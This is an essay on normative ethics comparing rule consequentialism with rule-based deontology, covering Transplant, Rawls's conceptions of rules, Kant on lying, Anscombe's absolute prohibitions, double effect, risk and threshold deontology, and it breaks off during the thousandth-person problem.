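# Rule Consequentialism and Rule-Based Deontology: How General Rules Bring the Two Doctrines Closer

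## What the two doctrines say and what rules do in each

Rule consequentialism and rule-based deontology are theories in normative ethics, the study of which acts are right or wrong and why. Textbooks usually present them as opposed. Consequentialists judge by results alone, while deontologists hold that some acts are wrong, and others obligatory, for reasons other than the value of their results. Yet people on both sides treat general rules such as "keep your promises" as central to morality, and a rule consequentialist and a deontologist will often give the same advice in the same words. How much they share beyond the words depends on what each takes a rule to be.

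### Act consequentialism and the surgeon

Act consequentialism, the simplest consequentialist view, has no essential place for rules. It holds that an act is wrong if and only if some available alternative would have had better results. Act utilitarianism, its best-known version, measures results by the sum of everyone's well-being, counting equal gains equally whoever receives them.

In *Act utilitarianism*, Eggleston (2014) explains the view as a ranking of possible worlds by their total well-being over their whole extent and duration. Suppose an agent can do any one of seven acts, each leading to a different world. If one world has the highest total, the act leading to it is obligatory and the other six are wrong. If several tie for the highest, the agent may do any of the acts leading to them. The fact that an act is a crime, or breaks a rule the whole society accepts, affects its rightness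 only if it affects these totals.

Many people find act consequentialism hard to accept once they meet a case called Transplant. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, describes a surgeon so good that the organs he transplants always take. Five of his patients will die today without new organs. Two need a lung each, two need a kidney each, and the fifth needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for a check-up. The surgeon asks him for his organs, and he sympathises but refuses. Everyone Thomson had asked said the surgeon may not operate anyway. But operating would save a net four lives. If nothing else of importance follows from the operation, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) points out, the act consequentialist must conclude that the surgeon is not only permitted but required to operate.

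Thomson compares Transplant with a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot, in which the driver of a trolley with failed brakes can steer away from five workmen onto a side track where there is one. Everybody she asked said that the driver may turn, so the reaction to Transplant is not a general refusal to count lives. Thomson also considers a version of Transplant in which the five are dying because the surgeon himself poisoned them, hoping to inherit under their wills, and he now repents. If they die, he will have murdered five people, whereas by operating he would kill one. She thinks he still plainly may not operate.

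An act consequentialist can reply that a clinic where such killings happened would soon have no patients. That is true, but it makes the objection to killing the young man depend on whether the news gets out, and we can stipulate that the killing stays secret. A more interesting reply is that a good surgeon would not calculate whether killing him has better consequences.

### What makes an act wrong, and how to decide

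That reply depends on separating a criterion of wrongness, which is what makes an act wrong, from a decision procedure, which is the method a person should use to decide how to act. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argued that critics who called the theory unworkable had confused the two, because difficulty in applying it from moment to moment counts against it as a decision procedure but not as a criterion.

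The right act and the act you ought to choose can differ even if you reason perfectly. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Deontology*, borrow an example from Donald Regan. You must choose between an act with an even chance of producing ten units of good or none and another that is certain to produce nine. Unknown to you, the first act would produce ten, so it is the right act by the act consequentialist criterion. But its expected value is only five, so you plainly ought to choose the second, even though it will turn out to have been wrong.

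Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality*, defines objective consequentialism as the view that the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good. Subjective consequentialism is the view that at every choice one should try to work out which act would do the most good, and then try to do it. Railton accepts the first view and rejects the second, because some emergencies leave no time to calculate, and because a person who insisted on calculating everything would first have to decide how long to deliberate, and before that how long to spend deciding that, and so on without end. Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" is committed to living in the way that really does the most good, and uses whatever habits of decision serve that aim.

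Most consequentialists agree with him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) gives four reasons why case-by-case calculation would be counterproductive. People often lack the information they need. Getting it can take more effort than the decision is worth. They make mistakes, especially in a hurry or where their own interests are involved. And if everyone knew that everyone else would lie or steal whenever the calculation seemed to favour it, nobody could trust anyone. Peter Singer and David Lewis argued that trust would survive, but the other three reasons are enough to make the case. Consequentialists almost never defend constant calculation, and instead recommend familiar rules, such as not harming the innocent, telling the truth, keeping promises, and looking after family and friends.

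So a philosopher who tells people to live by rules need not be a rule consequentialist. Rule consequentialism holds that rules are chosen solely for their good results and that these rules settle which acts are wrong. The set of rules with the best expected results is called the ideal code. Suppose the surgeon refuses to operate, even though killing the young man would have done the most good. An act consequentialist who recommends rules will say that the surgeon decided as he should have but did the wrong thing. A rule consequentialist will say that he did nothing wrong, because a code that let doctors kill patients for their organs would be a bad one.

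The idea goes back at least to 1712, when George Berkeley wrote that although the good of mankind determines the rule, our practice "must be always shaped immediately by the rule". But according to Eggleston, philosophers did not set out rule utilitarianism as a distinct rival to act utilitarianism until the 1950s.

### Three things a rule can be

*Two Concepts of Rules* (Rawls, 1955) distinguishes a summary conception of rules from a practice conception, and this distinction explains why the word "rule" causes so much confusion here.

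On the summary conception, a rule is a summary of how past cases were decided. Suppose someone with a fatal illness asks what is wrong with him, and the person he asks weighs the good and harm and decides not to tell him. If similar cases keep getting the same answer, people adopt the rule that one should not tell the fatally ill. The cases come before the rule and can be described without it. How good the rule is depends on how often it gives the answer that a flawless calculation would. People who always calculated perfectly would not need rules, and anyone may set a rule aside when a case looks unusual.

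The practice conception fits games better. Anybody can throw a ball or run across a field, but nobody can steal a base outside a game of baseball, because the rules are what make a certain run count as stealing a base. A batter who asks for a fourth strike, on the ground that four would be best on the whole this time, has not found an exception to the rule. People would assume he was joking. Rawls thinks that promising works in the same way. The point of making a promise is to give up one's freedom to decide later on general grounds, so that other people can plan. Someone who breaks a promise and explains only that breaking it was best on the whole has not grasped what promising is. (The practice may still allow some excuses, including that keeping the promise would have been extremely costly.)

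Rawls defends utilitarianism by separating the justification of an institution from the justification of actions within it. A legislator maintains prisons because they protect people, while a judge sends a man to prison because he broke the law. E. F. Carritt had objected that a utilitarian must approve of hanging an innocent man whenever it would deter enough crime. Rawls answers by imagining an institution that would allow this, which he calls "telishment". During a crime wave, senior officials could arrange the conviction of someone they knew to be innocent. Nobody could tell whether a convict was guilty, everyone would have reason to fear being next, and nothing would reliably keep the officials in check. Such an institution would be very unlikely to do more good than harm. This is a prediction about how institutions work, and Rawls claims only that his approach makes it much less likely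 that utilitarians will have to justify punishing the innocent.

On the summary conception, the surgeon can set aside the rule against killing in exactly the extraordinary case that Thomson describes. The practice conception does better, since being a doctor is an office with its own rules. But killing, unlike stealing a base, was possible before there were any practices, so nobody can object that the surgeon has misunderstood what killing is. Rawls did not offer his two conceptions as a complete list, and the prohibition on killing seems to need a different kind of rule, one with authority of its own. Such a rule gives the surgeon a reason not to break it even when he correctly believes that breaking it would do more good, and it applies to acts that would be possible without it.

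It is not obvious how a rule could have such authority. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed that a norm can both supply a reason to comply and disqualify some of the reasons against complying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontology mentions that deontologists seem to need this idea, and adds that it requires a good deal of defence. Rule consequentialists need it too, or something like it, because they tell the surgeon not to kill in a case where killing does more good by their own standard of value.

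### Deontology with general rules and without them

Deontologists disagree about what rules do. In his classic *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross listed several basic duties, including keeping promises, making amends for past wrongs, showing gratitude, not harming people and doing good. Ross thought that each duty always counts, but that when duties conflict, no higher rule decides between them and one has to use judgment. His principles therefore identify what matters in general but do not determine the final verdict. Immanuel Kant and T. M. Scanlon also accept a plurality of principles, but each thinks there is a test that every genuine principle must pass.

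Other deontologists distrust even principles as general as Ross's. Ross assumed that if a feature matters in its own right in one case, it must count the same way in every case. McNaughton and Rawling reply that a consideration might matter in its own right in some cases and not matter at all in others. Someone who takes this view might say that a promise normally binds in its own right but does not bind at all if it was obtained by fraud. Taken to its conclusion, this view leads to a deontology in which people judge case by case and treat rules as rough reminders. Deontologists of this kind have no code to compare with rule consequentialism's ideal code, so the comparison between the two doctrines mainly concerns deontologists who rely on general rules.

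Such deontologists most characteristically believe in constraints, which prohibit a kind of act even when breaking the prohibition would bring about more good or fewer acts of that kind. In Thomson's case of the repentant poisoner, the surgeon would commit fewer killings overall if he killed the young man, but killing him is still wrong. A believer in an absolute constraint against killing will also say that one must not kill an innocent person, even if that is the only way to stop a murderer from killing two others. Deontologists disagree about whether the answer could change if enough lives were at stake.

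Constraints look odd if one assumes that everybody has the same moral aim. A reason is agent-neutral if everyone shares it, and agent-relative if it essentially refers to the person whose reason it is. McNaughton and Rawling explain the difference in terms of common and distinct aims. Suppose someone can produce either ten units of good or five. If she produces ten, another person will produce none; if she produces five, the other will produce six. An act consequentialist tells her to produce five, because a total of eleven is better than ten and it makes no difference who produces the good. Similarly, a consequentialist who values parental care gives everyone the common aim that there should be as much of it as possible, which could mean neglecting one's own children to get two other families to look after theirs. On the ordinary view, each parent has the distinct aim of caring for his or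 her own children. A constraint against killing likewise gives each person the aim of not killing, which is different from the aim of there being as little killing as possible.

### Three ways of coming closer

Kagan (1992), in *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, distinguishes normative factors from their foundations, which helps clarify what it would mean for the two doctrines to meet. Suppose I can save a drowning woman only by stealing a boat. That her life is at stake counts in favour of taking it, and that the boat belongs to someone else counts against. If the woman is my wife, that may count too. Considerations like these are normative factors, and a theory of foundations explains why they count. One theorist might say that a factor matters because rational bargainers would agree to a rule about it, another that it matters because a rule about it does the most good. Two people can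 accept the same list of factors and disagree completely about foundations.

Counting verdicts as well, there are three things on which a rule consequentialist and a deontologist might agree.

The two doctrines might reach the same verdicts, forbidding, permitting and requiring the same acts. Both forbid the surgeon to operate, for example. But showing that they agree in general requires checking the hard cases, including those where following a rule leads to catastrophe and those where most people ignore the rule.

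Rule consequentialism and rule-based deontology might recognise the same kinds of reason. An act consequentialist who opposes the surgeon's operation will cite its effects, such as panic among other patients. A deontologist will say that operating would be killing a man who had refused. If the rule consequentialist also gives the deontologist's answer, and means it as a reason for this surgeon not to kill and not merely as a reason for everyone to reduce the number of killings, the two agree on the kind of reason as well as the verdict.

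Or they might give the same final justification, which explains why that reason counts. This is the most demanding kind of agreement, and the other two do not guarantee it. A deontologist can believe that everyone is better off where doctors never kill their patients, and still deny that this is why killing the young man is wrong.

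## Deontology with exceptionless rules

The deontologists furthest from consequentialism believe in absolute rules, which no amount of good can justify breaking. The two whom philosophers discuss most are Immanuel Kant and the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1919–2001). Kant thought that reason could test any principle of action, and that the prohibition on lying was absolute. Anscombe offered no such test, but she thought that certain kinds of act, above all killing innocent people as a means to an end, are unjust whatever the circumstances.

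### The lying promise

In 1785, Kant published a test for maxims, the principles on which people actually act. He holds that you should act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will to be a universal law.

In one of Kant's examples, a man needs money and knows that he will never be able to pay it back. He first states his maxim: whenever I think I need money, I will borrow it and promise to repay it, although I know that I never can. He then imagines that everyone in need acts on this maxim, as if it were a law of nature, and asks whether his plan would still work. It would not, because lenders would know that people in need promise repayment whether or not they can pay, and would laugh at him. The method works only as long as most people do not use it. He cannot will that everyone use it and also use it successfully himself, so he must give it up.

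This sounds like the question "what if everyone did that?", which a rule consequentialist might also ask. But Kant says that the reason to reject the maxim is not any disadvantage to oneself or to others, so he is not objecting that a world without promises would be poorer or less happy. Philosophers disagree about what sort of contradiction he had in mind. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, reads it as a practical contradiction, in which a method would stop achieving its purpose if everyone used it.

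Kant's test produces both strict and loose duties. A rich man who resolves never to help anyone can imagine a world in which nobody helps, but he cannot will it, because he will sometimes need help himself. Kant infers only a loose duty to help, which leaves people some choice about whom to help and how much. He infers a strict duty when nobody could even conceive of the maxim as a universal law, as with the lying promise. A strict duty takes priority when it conflicts with a loose one.

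Kant also states his principle as the formula of humanity, which requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. The borrower violates this formula too. The lender wrongly believes he will be repaid, so he cannot agree to what the borrower is actually doing.

This shows at most that nobody may borrow money on a false promise. Someone who lies for another reason acts on a different maxim and would have to test it separately. An absolute ban on lying needs a further argument, which Kant tried to supply in 1797.

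### The murderer's question

In 1797 the French writer Benjamin Constant complained of a German philosopher who thought it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asked whether a friend of ours he was pursuing was hiding in our house. Jens Timmermann, in the *Introduction* to his book *Kant and the Supposed Right to Lie* (2025), explains that Kant had not defended this view in print, and that the case was ancient. Augustine told of a bishop named Firmus who hid a man from the emperor's messengers, told them he would neither lie nor betray him, and held firm under torture. Kant could have disowned the view, but he defended it in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797). He also made the case harder by considering only situations in which one cannot avoid answering yes or no.

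Constant had proposed that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others. Kant answers that the lie may do no wrong to the murderer, but it wrongs mankind in general, because it tends to make people stop believing declarations, and contracts depend on that belief. He also argues that a liar is responsible for the consequences of the lie. Suppose you say that your friend is out, and he really has slipped out without your noticing. If the murderer then meets him in the street and kills him, you are responsible for the death. If you tell the truth and your friend dies, the harm is an accident for which justice cannot blame you. Finally, Kant claims that exceptions would destroy the universality that principles require, and that anyone who asks permission to consider possible exceptions before speaking is already a potential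 liar.

None of these arguments is very good. One lie to a murderer will not damage anyone's trust in contracts, and a general practice of lying to murderers would not damage it much. Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant’s ‘murderer at the door’*, calls the argument about contracts "woefully inadequate" and points out that a Göttingen theologian, Johann David Michaelis, had published it in 1750. The argument about responsibility blames the liar for bad luck but treats a disaster that the truthful person could foresee as an accident. A rule can also contain exceptions and still apply to everyone. For example, "Return what you have borrowed, unless its owner has gone mad and it is a weapon" binds all borrowers equally.

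Nisenbaum (2025), in *Getting at the Root of Evil*, considers a more sympathetic reading, on which Kant's essay is about law. On this reading, public rights depend on citizens being able to will things jointly, which they cannot do if they are entitled to deceive each other. But as Nisenbaum says, Kant does not consider that the murderer is already attacking the legal order that the lie would supposedly damage.

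Korsgaard thinks that Kant's formula of universal law permits lying to the murderer at the door. A murderer who asks questions presumably hides his purpose, so he believes that you do not know what he is and has no reason to expect a lie. The lie would therefore still work if everyone always lied to murderers in disguise, whereas a false promise stops working when everyone makes it. The formula of humanity forbids the lie, because a person cannot agree to a deception while it is deceiving him, even if he is a murderer. So the two formulas, which Kant thought equivalent, disagree about the lie.

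This argument depends on the murderer's deceit, not his wickedness. Korsgaard admits that it would also permit you to lie to a philanthropist who you know is pretending to conduct a survey while he looks for deserving people to give money to. Timmermann objects that in the traditional story the murderer does not pretend, but comes in with his sword drawn. Korsgaard says that in such a case you should refuse to reply, but that if he forces you to reply you may lie in self-defence, as you may meet force with force. Alexander Pruss, in *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, denies that there is any disagreement to explain, because he thinks the universal law formula forbids the lie too.

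Korsgaard concludes that Kant's ethics needs two levels. The formula of humanity describes how people should treat one another in ordinary life. When someone is trying to use your honesty as a tool for evil, it becomes a goal to work towards, and only the universal law formula remains beyond compromise. She thinks that a good person would tell the lie. This loosens the rule against lying, but without weighing harms, since what licenses the lie is the murderer's attempt to use you and not the size of the loss. (Derek Parfit later argued that the universal law formula, suitably revised, leads to rule consequentialism.)

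The German philosopher J. G. Fichte, who discussed the case of the murderer at the door in 1798, allowed no exception to the rule against lying. He thought the householder should tell the murderer that he owes him no answer, urge him to give up his plan, and, if he refuses, take the friend's side against him. According to Fichte, people who think that only a lie can save the friend are really afraid for themselves. His solution is attractive, but a householder whose own life is threatened may save nobody by following it.

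### Anscombe's prohibitions

Anscombe's list of absolute rules is much shorter. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958) she distinguishes acts that are unjust in normal circumstances from acts that are unjust in themselves. Taking someone's property without permission is normally unjust, but it might not be if you used his machine to cause an explosion that diverted a flood, even though the explosion destroyed the machine. No circumstances could make it just to get a court to execute a man you know to be innocent.

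Elizabeth Anscombe complained that English moral philosophers since Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, had all given up absolute prohibitions, and that their other disagreements mattered little in comparison. Her complaint applies to W. D. Ross as well as to the utilitarians he attacked, because he held that any duty can give way to a weightier one. Her most important prohibition concerns killing. Deng (2025), in *Elizabeth Anscombe on Just War, Legitimate Killing, and Double Effect*, takes the central thesis of her writing on war to be that nothing can justify deliberately killing innocent people.

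Her position is easier to defend than Kant's because she claims less. It is much easier to believe that nobody may ever frame an innocent man and have him hanged than to believe that every lie is wrong. But an absolutist with only one rule still has to answer the same objections.

### When duties conflict

If two absolute rules could require incompatible acts, at least one of them would not be absolute. In an early example of such a conflict, from Plato's *Republic*, a man has promised to return a friend's weapons, but the friend has since gone mad. If keeping promises and protecting people from harm are both absolute duties, the man will do wrong whether or not he returns the weapons.

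Absolutists try to keep their rules from conflicting by making them all prohibitions, because a person can obey any number of prohibitions at once by doing nothing. This works only if the prohibitions cover what people do, not what they merely allow. Suppose you have one rope and can throw it either to one drowning man or to two others. If failing to save counted as killing, you would break the rule against killing whichever way you threw it.

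The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways in which deontologists narrow what counts as causing a death. One can fail to prevent a death, help another person to cause it, turn an existing threat from many people towards fewer, or hasten a death that was about to happen anyway. So when a falling man is about to drag his rescuer down with him, the rescuer may cut the rope. On this view none of these is strictly a killing, and good enough results can justify them. (Not everyone will welcome the consequences. If gunmen threaten your family, you may drive them to the place where they will kill a policeman, though you may not kill him yourself.)

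The other way to narrow a rule is by intention. The doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology, holds that we must never intend an evil such as the death of an innocent person, either as an end or as a means, but that we may sometimes do things that we foresee will lead to one. In *War and Murder*, Anscombe (1961) explains why an absolutist needs this doctrine. Suppose an innocent person will die unless I do something wicked. If I am as answerable for the foreseen results of refusing as for what I do, then refusing makes me his murderer. Every option is then a murder, and I can only choose the least bad one, so the prohibition is no longer absolute. Double effect keeps it absolute, because when I refuse, his death is neither my aim nor my means.

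These replies keep the rules strict, so they depend on the distinctions. Critics deny that it matters whether a surgeon intends a death or only foresees it with certainty. The legal scholar Leo Katz also worries that people can escape a prohibition by redescribing their aims, in a kind of moral tax avoidance. The surgeon in Transplant, the case in which one patient's organs could save five, might say that he intends only to remove the organs and foresees that the patient will die. Anscombe thought this an abuse of the doctrine, because a person cannot choose a means and then decline to intend it by an inner act of will. Similarly, a servant who holds the ladder for a burglar cannot say that he intends only to keep his job.

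Another response to conflict is to write exceptions into the rule. Samuel Johnson thought that, as a general rule, people should never lie, but that you may lie to a murderer who asks which way a man has gone, because you have a prior obligation not to betray the man. Kant rejected such exceptions. He allowed intermediate principles to specify how a principle applies, but not to contain exceptions to it.

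Whether a written exception makes a rule less strict depends on its content. Johnson's exception permits a lie when the speaker has a prior obligation to the victim. Someone could add it to the rule against lying and then follow the longer rule without exception, however much good a different lie might do. But an exception for any lie that prevents much more harm than it causes would make the speaker weigh harms each time, as a Rossian does openly, and calling that rule absolute would be misleading.

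People may also be unable to complete the list of exceptions. Adam Smith considered a traveller who promises money to a highwayman to save his life. No court should enforce the promise, but Smith thought that a man of honour would give it some weight, and that no general rule could determine how much in every case. If he is right, at least some duties have exceptions that people can recognise only when they meet them, and anyone who claims to follow an exceptionless rule about promising is using judgment without admitting it.

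### Catastrophe

The most familiar objection to absolute rules is that following one could lead to disaster. Kant accepts this. He says that the duty of truthfulness remains however great the disadvantage that follows from it, and that if a truthful answer helps a murderer find his victim, the murderer is still the one who commits the murder. Kant's belief in God made this position easier to accept. Korsgaard explains that he thought we need to believe in a moral author of the world, who has arranged things so that our right actions eventually contribute to a good outcome. An absolutist without that faith has to admit that doing right may end in disaster and that nothing will make up for it.

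Anscombe faced the objection in a real case. In 1956 Oxford University proposed to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who as president had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Anscombe (1956) opposed the degree in her pamphlet *Mr Truman's Degree*. Truman's defenders said that the bombs had saved a huge number of lives by making an invasion of Japan unnecessary. She agreed that, given the conditions, they probably had. She still thought Truman was guilty of murder, because he had chosen to kill innocent people as a means to his ends. She also objected to the conditions, arguing that the Allies faced a choice between bombing and invading because they had insisted on unconditional surrender.

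Two years later, in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, she refused to discuss the question. She did not want to argue with anyone who thought, in advance, that it was open to question whether one should rule out having an innocent man executed. Such a person, she wrote, has a corrupt mind. When she read the paper to an audience, somebody asked what a government should do if it had to execute an innocent man or face a hydrogen bomb war. She replied that the example assumes that there are only two possible courses, compliance and open defiance. In real life the government might pretend to comply and arrange for the victim to escape. (Kant would have ruled out the pretence.)

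This is a good answer to people who use invented emergencies to defend what governments actually do, but not to a philosopher who stipulates that nothing else will work. Faced with that stipulation, Anscombe can only accept the result, as Kant did, or refuse to go on. Her reason for refusing was that people who practise making hypothetical decisions to do terrible things become readier to approve of similar acts when circumstances are not desperate. She may well be right, but this is a claim about effects, so a rule consequentialist could adopt it as a reason for teaching a rule without exceptions.

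A deontologist can keep the rule strict by accepting the result or by refusing the question. Many deontologists find both responses unacceptable and say that constraints give way when enough lives are at stake. Korsgaard sees a difficulty in this view, because if very bad consequences justify breaking a rule, it is not clear why slightly bad ones do not.

### Risk

People are rarely certain that an act will kill an innocent person. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) that this uncertainty is a problem even for absolutists who are willing to accept every catastrophe.

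In their example, a skier is heading in a direction that will set off an avalanche and kill ten people. You can save them only by shooting him. He may be trying to kill them, in which case he is not innocent, or he may have no idea of the danger. An absolutist who forbids the shot if there is any chance that the skier is innocent will also have to close the criminal courts, since no conviction is certain. So some risk must be acceptable, up to a limit. Suppose the limit is 5%.

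Suppose two skiers on different slopes each threaten ten people, and each has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. Shooting either one is within the limit. But the chance that both are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16%, so shooting both carries a 7.84% chance of killing at least one innocent person, which is over the limit. The absolutist therefore seems to permit each shot but forbid taking both, even though the second shot saves as many people as the first at the same risk. With seventeen such skiers, shooting all of them carries a more than 50% chance of killing at least one innocent person.

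Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that the absolutist should not add these risks together. The prohibition protects individuals, and each skier can demand only that you not shoot him if the chance that he is innocent is too great. That chance is 4% for each skier. Neither bears the combined risk of 7.84%, so neither can complain of it, and you may shoot both.

This seems right about the two skiers, but it is less helpful if both risks fall on one person. Suppose a quarry owner does two things, each with an independent 4% chance of killing the same neighbour. Together they expose him to a 7.84% risk, and the absolutist must again forbid the pair. That may be the correct answer. But once the neighbour has survived the first risk, the second exposes him to only 4%, and the absolutist has to decide whether the first still counts against the limit.

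The reply keeps the rule strict as long as the limit on risk stays fixed. But most people would accept a greater chance of shooting an innocent man to save a thousand people than to save ten. An absolutist who raises the limit when more lives are at stake is weighing the risk to one person against the benefit to others, which an absolute rule was supposed to prevent.

### Breaking a rule to prevent more breaches

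The earlier case of Thomson's repentant surgeon, who could reduce the number of people he murders by killing one more, illustrates the paradox of deontology. If killing innocent people is so terrible, why is it wrong to kill one to prevent five such killings? The objector is asking the absolutist to care about the killings that the rule itself forbids, so the absolutist cannot answer the objection by saying that consequentialists care about the wrong things.

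The usual reply is that constraints are agent-relative, and so give nobody the aim of minimising killings in general. This keeps the rule strict, but the duty can't be to kill as few people as possible over my life, because then I would have a reason to kill one person today to stop myself from killing five tomorrow. The duty must be not to kill now, whatever I or anybody else may do later. Some people find this self-absorbed, since it lets me avoid doing wrong myself while the world gets worse. The reply also describes the structure of constraints without explaining why morality should include any.

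Another reply appeals to the separateness of persons. Every wrong is done to somebody, and nobody suffers the sum of five wrongs, so five killings are not worse than one in any way that could justify committing one to prevent five. This reply also keeps the rule strict, but few deontologists accept what it implies. If wrongs do not add up because nobody suffers the total, then neither do deaths. There would be no reason to turn a trolley away from five people towards one and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, no reason not to turn it from one person towards five.

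A third way out is Raz's idea that a norm can give people a reason not to act on some of the reasons against complying with it. He calls this an exclusionary reason. In one of his examples, an officer orders a soldier to requisition a van. The soldier may think the order is a mistake, but the order is a reason for him not to act on his own view. In the same way, a constraint against killing might require people to disregard the five killings they could prevent.

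That explains how somebody could rationally refuse to kill one to save five, but not why the rule should have such authority. Raz thinks that an authority is normally legitimate when people will act better on the reasons they already have by obeying it than by deciding for themselves. This is a plausible account of officers' authority over soldiers. Applied to the rule against killing, it would mean that the rule binds us because we act better by following it than by using our own judgment, which is close to what a rule consequentialist believes. So Raz's idea can keep the rule strict in practice, but it weakens the claim that the rule's authority has nothing to do with results.

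The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell has a newer version of the paradox, about what we should hope for. Five people are each about to murder a different victim, and a sixth person, the agent, may be able to stop them by killing someone himself. There are four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | What the agent does | People killed |
|---|---|---|
| Standing by | Nothing | 5 |
| Successful prevention | Kills one person and stops the five murders | 1 |
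| Failed prevention | Kills one person but stops nothing | 6 |
| Murder for fun | Kills one person for no reason | 6 |

Chappell assumes that if an act is wrong, then in general both the agent and bystanders should prefer that he not do it. So a deontologist must prefer standing by to successful prevention. Successful prevention is in turn vastly preferable to failed prevention, in which five more people die. "Vastly" here means by more than the difference that one ordinary murder makes. Failed prevention is no worse than murder for fun, since the same number of people die and the agent at least meant well. It follows that standing by is vastly preferable to murder for fun, which is a contradiction, because these two outcomes differ by exactly one ordinary murder.

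Kieran Setiya, who believes in constraints, accepts something close to the first step. He thinks that once a victim can be saved only by wrongly killing someone else, the damage is in a sense already done. Chappell replies that it would then hardly matter whether the five survive, which is hard to reconcile with the view that killing is very serious.

A deontologist who relies on agent-relative reasons can respond better by denying that bystanders must share the agent's preferences. Committing a murder himself may matter much more to the agent than an ordinary murder by someone else, so he can think murder for fun vastly worse than standing by. Bystanders can prefer successful prevention, because fewer people die. The rule stays strict, but bystanders may now hope that the agent will break it. Chappell asks why the agent should care about the wrongness of an act that everybody else has good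 reason to want. This question is at least as awkward for a rule consequentialist as for an absolutist, because the rule consequentialist's own standard of value implies that everyone should hope that the surgeon in Transplant operates.

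## Deontology that lets consequences override a rule

Deontologists who reject absolute rules can soften them in two main ways. They can follow Ross and weigh duties against each other, or they can adopt threshold deontology, which keeps a constraint almost as strict as Anscombe's until the consequences of obeying it become bad enough to override it.

### Ross's seven duties

Ross called his basic duties prima facie duties. He regretted the phrase, which is Latin for "at first sight", because it suggests a duty that may turn out to be an illusion. If I have promised to meet a friend and come across an accident on the way, the promise still counts in favour of going, even though I ought to stop and help. Ross compared this with gravity, where several bodies pull on an object in different directions and its actual movement depends on all the pulls together.

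His full list in *The Right and the Good* has seven duties:

| Duty | What gives rise to it |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | I have made a promise (Ross thought that speaking to people usually implies a promise not to lie) |
| Reparation | I have wronged somebody |
| Gratitude | Somebody has done me a service |
| Justice | People's happiness does not match what they deserve |
| Beneficence | I can make other people better off |
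| Self-improvement | I can improve my own character or understanding |
| Non-maleficence | I could injure somebody |

Ross left conflicts between duties to judgment, but he thought that the duties to keep promises, repair wrongs and repay services carry a great deal of weight. He also thought that not harming people normally matters more than helping them, so we should not steal from one person to give alms to another. He admitted that we can never be certain what we should do in a particular case.

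In Ross's best-known example, keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for the person I made it to, while doing something else would produce 1,001 units for another person, to whom I have promised nothing. All other consequences are equally good, including any effect on people's trust in promises. An act consequentialist must say that I should break the promise for one extra unit of good. Ross thought that I should keep it, and that only a much greater difference would justify breaking it.

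A big enough difference in consequences does justify breaking the rule, which looks like a concession to consequentialism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a dilemma. If good results can defeat a prima facie duty, the view is in danger of collapsing into consequentialism. If only other duties can defeat it, the view may amount to a long list of rules that includes their exceptions and priorities.

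Ross answers the first charge by saying that beneficence is one duty among several. When I rightly break a promise to relieve somebody's distress, he says, my reason is that relieving distress is more of a duty in the circumstances, not that it will produce more good. The two reasons give different results in the numerical example. If a duty weighed only as much as the good that fulfilling it produced, the promise would weigh 1,000 and lose. It wins, so some of its weight must come from my having given my word.

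A consequentialist could supply the missing weight by treating a kept promise as good in itself, worth 500 units, say. Keeping the promise would then produce 1,500 units of good, and breaking it 1,001. But this view implies that I should break my promise whenever that would get two other people to keep theirs, whereas Ross's duty of fidelity is a duty to keep my own promises.

On the second charge, Ross thought that a duty keeps some force even when it is overridden. Someone who rightly breaks a promise should feel some compunction and make it up to the person who was relying on it. If the rule about promises had contained an exception for accidents, there would be nothing to make up for.

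Ross gives the least guidance on how the number of lives at stake affects our duties. He thought we should not generally kill one person to keep another alive, but he did not say whether we should kill one to save five, or five thousand. Philosophers disagree about whether his list needs a deeper principle to settle such questions.

### A threshold for each wrong

The legal philosopher Michael Moore called himself a "threshold deontologist" in a 1989 article about torture. Larry Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) rejects the view but describes it clearly. On this view, one may not torture or kill an innocent person to save two or three others, even if that would do more good. But when enough people are in danger, the act becomes permissible, and perhaps obligatory.

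Let w be the seriousness of a wrong, h the harm that committing it would avert, and T(w) the threshold for a wrong of that seriousness. A person may commit the wrong only if h > T(w). Moore compares the threshold to a dam, an image he credits to Joseph Raz. Water can rise far behind the dam without affecting the land below, until it spills over.

In the simplest version T is fixed, so the same amount of harm must be at stake to justify any wrong. This is implausible. If T were 1,000 lives for every wrong, I could not lie to the murderer at the door to save my friend, or even 999 friends. More plausibly, T rises with w. As the philosopher Samantha Brennan says, it takes much less to justify punching somebody on the nose than to justify killing him.

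For the gravest wrongs, threshold deontologists set T high. Thomas Nagel suggested that saving fifty people might justify a murder. Moore thought that almost no interrogator would ever in real life face a danger great enough to justify torturing an innocent person. With T that high, the view differs from absolutism only in catastrophes. (Rule consequentialists provide for catastrophes too, with a disaster rule in the ideal code.)

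The formula also needs a way to measure h, since it isn't obvious that small harms add up. Few people think preventing a million minor headaches would justify a murder. Brennan therefore proposes that a harm counts towards the threshold only if it exceeds some minimum for each person, and that at least one of the people saved must have as much at stake as the victim. Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, objects to the second condition. Suppose a million people will each lose a thumb unless I cut off one person's arm. Under Brennan's proposal I may not do this, however many thumbs are at stake. But if somebody else's arm is also in danger, the thumbs count. Cook prefers to say that headaches always count a little, though they would probably never be enough on their own to justify a murder.

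### The thousandth person

Suppose that killing an innocent person becomes permissible once 1,000 lives are at risk. A bomb is about to kill 999 people, and the only way to stop it is to kill an innocent bystander. Nobody may kill him, because one too few lives are at risk. But if someone brings one more person within range of the bomb, killing the bystander becomes permissible, and it will save the newcomer along with the 999. So the way to rescue the 999 seems to be to endanger one more person.

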